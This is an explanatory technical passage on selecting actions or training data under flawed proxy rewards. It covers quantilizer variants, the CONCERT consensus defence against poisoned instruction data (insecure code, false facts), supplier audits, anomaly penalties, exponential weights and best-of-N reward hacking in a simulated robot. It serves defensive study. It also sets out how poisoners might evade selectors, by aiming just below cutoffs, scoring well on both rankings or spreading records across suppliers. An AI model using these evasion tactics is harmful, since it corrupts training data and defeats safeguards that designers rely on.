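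Another participant argued that trimming can be optimal under a different assumption about the proxy. An ordinary quantilizer is the best response when the designer knows only the average error. If the proxy becomes unreliable faster towards the top than this assumes, the best rule may leave out the top actions. A designer who knew the full distributions of the true value and the error could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there, without randomizing. But the participant warned that small mistakes about those distributions can greatly change the answer.

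Trimming also achieves less when harm is spread through the upper part of the ranking. In the earlier bell-curve example, harmful demonstrations made up 1 per cent of the record, and their scores were lower on average but more varied. Keeping the top 1 per cent gives a harmful share of about 1.3 per cent. Discarding the top 0.14 per cent first, where harm is most concentrated, reduces that share only to about 1.1 per cent.

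The obvious response for a malicious contributor who learns about the rule is to aim for a slightly lower score. This takes more information than aiming for the highest possible score. In the threat model Ren and colleagues use, attackers can score their own records with a copy of the selector, but they can't see the cutoff, because it depends on everyone else's records and on how many the designer keeps. Such an attacker might have to submit records with a range of scores and accept that some will fail.

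### Choosing among nearly equal scores

A related design picks at random among all actions whose scores are close to the maximum, whatever their percentile. This excludes the many mediocre actions that an ordinary quantilizer lets in when q is large. However, nearly all the actions close to the maximum may be harmful.

This rule can fail badly, as it does in the support desk example. Closing tickets unread is the only behaviour that scores within 10 per cent of the best, so the agent does nothing else. This has the same effect as setting q to 1 per cent, although the designer did not choose that value.

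The design works better if the score stops rising once the work is good enough. One proposal is to reward an agent for making only one paperclip and to leave simple tools within reach. At least one safe plan would clearly earn the full reward, and there are probably many similar plans. If the support desk stopped counting at six tickets per hour, three of the four ways of working would tie for the best score. Together they have half of the base probability, so the harmful share would be 2 per cent. With a limit of nine, only two would tie and the share would be 10 per cent. The designer has to know what level of performance is enough and that plenty of harmless actions reach it.

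### Requiring two rankings to agree

A designer with two proxy rewards, A and B, can keep only the actions that clear a cutoff on both. Let S_A and S_B be the survival rates of harmful demonstrations on each ranking, and J the share that survive both. If the two rankings make independent errors about harmful demonstrations, clearing one cutoff says nothing about clearing the other, so

J = S_A · S_B

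If their errors coincide, every harmful demonstration that clears the stricter cutoff clears the other one too:

J = min(S_A, S_B)

If a share q of the base distribution clears both cutoffs, the harmful share is εJ/q. The next table again uses ten harmful demonstrations among 10,000, with 100 demonstrations clearing both cutoffs.

| Harmful survival rate on A | Harmful survival rate on B | Harmful share if errors are independent | Harmful share if errors coincide |
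|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

If every harmful demonstration clears A, as might happen if someone wrote them to score well on A, independence makes no difference and only the fraction that clears B matters.

When the two rankings order benign demonstrations differently, requiring a high score on both weakens selection on each. If the rankings are unrelated, a designer who wants to keep 1 per cent of the record has to accept the top 10 per cent on each. With bell-curve scores, the selected demonstrations then average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on each ranking, compared with 2.67 for the top 1 per cent on a single ranking. The looser cutoff also makes it easier for harmful demonstrations to pass B. Ideally, B would score good work as A does but give low scores to the harmful demonstrations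 that A scores highly, so the designer has to know something about how B scores those kinds of harm.

### The consensus defence

Ren and colleagues applied a version of this rule, which they call CONCERT, as the second-selector check on their training data. It converts each selector's scores to percentile ranks, gives each record the worse of its two ranks, and keeps the intended number of records with the best results. A record in the top 1 per cent on one selector and the top 40 per cent on the other counts as top 40 per cent. Because only ranks matter, the designer doesn't have to put the two scores on a common scale.

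Picking the partner whose ranking differs most from the original selector's requires no labels. But more than 90 per cent of the records were clean, so the difference comes mostly from how the two rank clean records. A large difference therefore doesn't prove that the partner ranks the harmful records low.

The amplification factor fell from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code and from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts. In a selection of 825 records from a pool of 5,500 with 500 harmful ones, the false-facts drop corresponds to a fall from about 270 harmful records to about 50.

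Choosing a partner was easier than these results might suggest. The code test had only one candidate, IFD, which rejected all the harmful code by itself. The false-facts test had three candidates, with amplification factors of 3.63 (IFD), 0.17 (AlpaGasus) and 0.09 when used alone. The rule picked AlpaGasus. If it had picked IFD, both selectors would have favoured the harmful records.

AlpaGasus alone therefore let in fewer false facts than the consensus. When two rankings disagree, filling the same quota from both means going further down each, which readmits some harmful records. Ren and colleagues prefer the consensus because it kept 96 per cent of the valuable clean records that the original selector found, while switching to AlpaGasus kept 51 per cent. For code, the figures were 90 and 60 per cent. A designer who cares much more about harm than quality might still switch to AlpaGasus.

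Taking the worse rank also did better than averaging the two ranks. With averaging, the 223 selected records included seven harmful code records, because an excellent rank on one selector can make up for a poor one on the other.

The defence also improved the trained models. Without it, models gave insecure answers to 56, 56 and 41 of 90 coding prompts in three training runs, compared with none in any run with it. The harm from false facts fell by 75 per cent in a single run.

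The defence guarantees that every selected record is in the top t of both rankings, where t is the worst rank among the selected records. It doesn't limit how many of those records are harmful. An attacker who scores well on both rankings gets through, and because the partner rule is public, an attacker can work out which partner the designer will use.

Ren and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker generate several versions of each record and submit the one with the best consensus rank. No insecure-code records were selected, even when the attacker had 32 versions to choose from. On a weaker pool of false facts, the amplification factor rose from 0.44 to 0.56, well below the 1.64 for the original selector alone. However, the attacker could only choose among versions from a fixed generator, and nobody tested one that learns to write for both selectors.

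### Who supplied the selected records?

CONCERT also includes an audit of suppliers, which uses a different kind of knowledge, namely who produced each record. If a supplier contributed n of N records and the selection keeps k, chance alone would put x of that supplier's records in the selection with probability

C(n, x) · C(N − n, k − x) / C(N, k)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. The audit adds up the probabilities of the observed number and all higher ones, and flags the supplier if the total is very small.

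Suppose four clerks contribute five recordings each, and a quantilizer keeps four of the 20, including three by the same clerk. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four recordings from 20, 155 include at least three by this clerk, so the chance of this would be 3.2 per cent if the selection were random. Because the designer is checking four clerks, one of them may stand out by luck. Holm's method, a standard correction for this, would require a probability below 1.25 per cent to flag the first clerk. Three recordings are therefore not enough, but four would be, because the chance of that is 0.1 per cent.

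The audit works well when all the harmful records come from one supplier and badly when an attacker spreads them across several. With six suppliers, the detection rate under Holm's method was 28.5 per cent for false facts and 17.25 per cent for insecure code. A more permissive correction raised these rates to 48 and 34 per cent. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the records among suppliers so that any over-representation was due to chance, Holm's method still flagged at least one supplier in 3 to 5 per cent of simulations.

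An honest supplier whose work is unusually good also gets selected more often than expected by chance, so the audit can identify people to investigate but can't show whether they are malicious. This is a serious limitation for human demonstrations, because the audit would flag both the best clerk and the cleverest fraudster. The audit also misses any exploit that the whole staff uses, since nobody is then over-represented. And it can't be applied directly to the outputs of a learned base policy, which have no individual supplier.

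### Marking down unusual actions

A pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from the score of any action whose score may be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unreliability from how unusual a response looks. They train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the scoring model's internal features. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual responses, so the prediction error serves as the penalty.

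They tested this with best-of-N on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sampling up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics and general reasoning. The table gives accuracy at the best N and, after the slash, at N = 512.

| Answers ranked by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
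|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Proxy reward minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Pessimism prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the other two tests, the best method ignored the proxy reward and returned the most ordinary-looking answer. Those results are better evidence that the proxy was poor than that pessimism corrected it.

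The weight of the penalty also affects accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the features of a random network instead of the scoring model, accuracy was at most 74.9 per cent across the weights they tried.

A penalty on unusual actions changes a quantilizer's ranking but not its 1/q cap on amplification. The penalty reduces amplification only if harmful actions look more unusual than good ones. That may be true of an exploit that hardly anyone has used. It is much less likely for a fraudulent payment with perfect paperwork, or for a shortcut so common that the predictor has learned it as ordinary behaviour. The penalty also lowers the ranking of brilliant but unconventional work.

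### Exponential weights

The rules so far all have a hard cutoff. A softer rule gives every action some probability and favours higher scores. The usual form multiplies each action's base probability by e^(r/β) and then renormalizes, where r is the proxy reward and β sets how soft the rule is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting distribution as the exact maximizer of the proxy reward minus a KL penalty of weight β.

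If a harmful action scores Δ higher than a harmless one, the rule multiplies the odds of choosing it over the harmless one by

e^(Δ/β)

This factor has no upper bound like the quantilizer's 1/q. In a quantilizer, how far an action scores above the cutoff doesn't affect its probability, but under this rule a large enough lead in score can outweigh any base rate.

Computing exponential weights exactly is impractical for a language model because every possible output would need a score. Soft best-of-N approximates them by drawing N outputs and picking one with probability proportional to e^(r/β). A very large β makes the pick uniform, and a very small one gives ordinary best-of-N. The approximation restores the cap of best-of-N, so no output becomes more than N times as likely.

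The following table compares the rules when 0.1 per cent of actions are harmful, all harmless actions have the same score, and harmful ones score Δ higher.

| Δ/β | Exponential weights | Soft best-of-N, N = 100 | Quantilizer, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 96% | 9.5% | 10% |

Exponential weights are therefore safer than a quantilizer when harmful actions score slightly higher than the others, but far more dangerous when they score much higher. Before choosing them, a designer needs to know that the proxy never overrates a harmful action by many times β. A score with a fixed range gives some protection, since Δ can't exceed the range.

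A KL penalty doesn't cap how much a rule can amplify any single action, because it restricts only the average departure from the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer that keeps exactly the top 1 per cent has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and takes a one-in-a-million action at most once in 10,000 choices. Another rule with the same divergence could take that action about 38 per cent of the time.

Applying the exponential to percentile ranks instead of raw scores restores the cap. With ranks between 0 and 1 and λ = 1/β, no action becomes more than λ/(1 − e^−λ) times as likely. For λ = 100 the cap is 100, the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer. The average selected action is at the 99th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer, as expected from Taylor's theorem.

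Khalaf and colleagues also propose a way to choose the strength of selection. They prove that for best-of-N and some similar rules, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for this turning point, but it needs true rewards for a sample of outputs. At a contamination rate of 0.1 per cent, a sample of 500 outputs has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones, and would then provide no evidence of the harm that strong selection amplifies.

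### A flawed simulator choosing for a robot

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured how imperfect selection affects safety. A learned policy for a simulated robot arm proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, and a second simulator predicted each one's outcome and scored it for progress and safety. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, then chose again. The researchers added one of three errors to the second simulator: noise in the positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times each and counted the runs in which the robot broke a safety rule, such as by touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

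Over all 60 tasks, selection with a flawed simulator slightly lowered the violation rate, from 10.3 per cent with no selection to 9.1 per cent with 75 candidates. A perfect simulator lowered it to 4.5 per cent. The 1.2-point drop with the flawed simulator is smaller than its standard error, roughly estimated at 1.4 points, so the safest reading is that the simulator's errors removed most of the benefit without making the robot more dangerous overall.

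Violations did rise in some cases. In a banana-placing task, they rose from 40 per cent with five candidates to 80 per cent with 50, with ten runs behind each figure. In a group of tasks near people, they rose from 10 per cent with 30 candidates to 18 per cent with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they show the effect. Both comparisons are with weaker selection, not with the unselected policy.

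The individual choices are better evidence of amplification. Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions under position noise with a rule that considered only movements the simulator predicted to be safe. The rule picked a movement that was actually unsafe 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. No rule that relies on the same simulator's predictions can screen out these movements, because the simulator predicted they were safe.

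They also tried soft best-of-N with four settings. The table shows the setting they report as an improvement for each type of error. Without selection, the policy finished 43.8 per cent of its runs safely and broke a rule in 10.3 per cent.

| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75: safe completions / violations | Soft best-of-75: safe completions / violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% |
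| Arm too strong | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the same runs served both to choose the settings and to measure the gains. The weak arm also did best with fairly sharp selection, and the noisy positions with selection eight times softer, so a designer would have to know what kind of error the simulator makes. Adjusting the weights on progress and safety had the same drawback. Combined with soft selection, it cut violations from 18 to 4 per cent in the tasks near people, but with an arm that was too weak it made both safety and completion worse.
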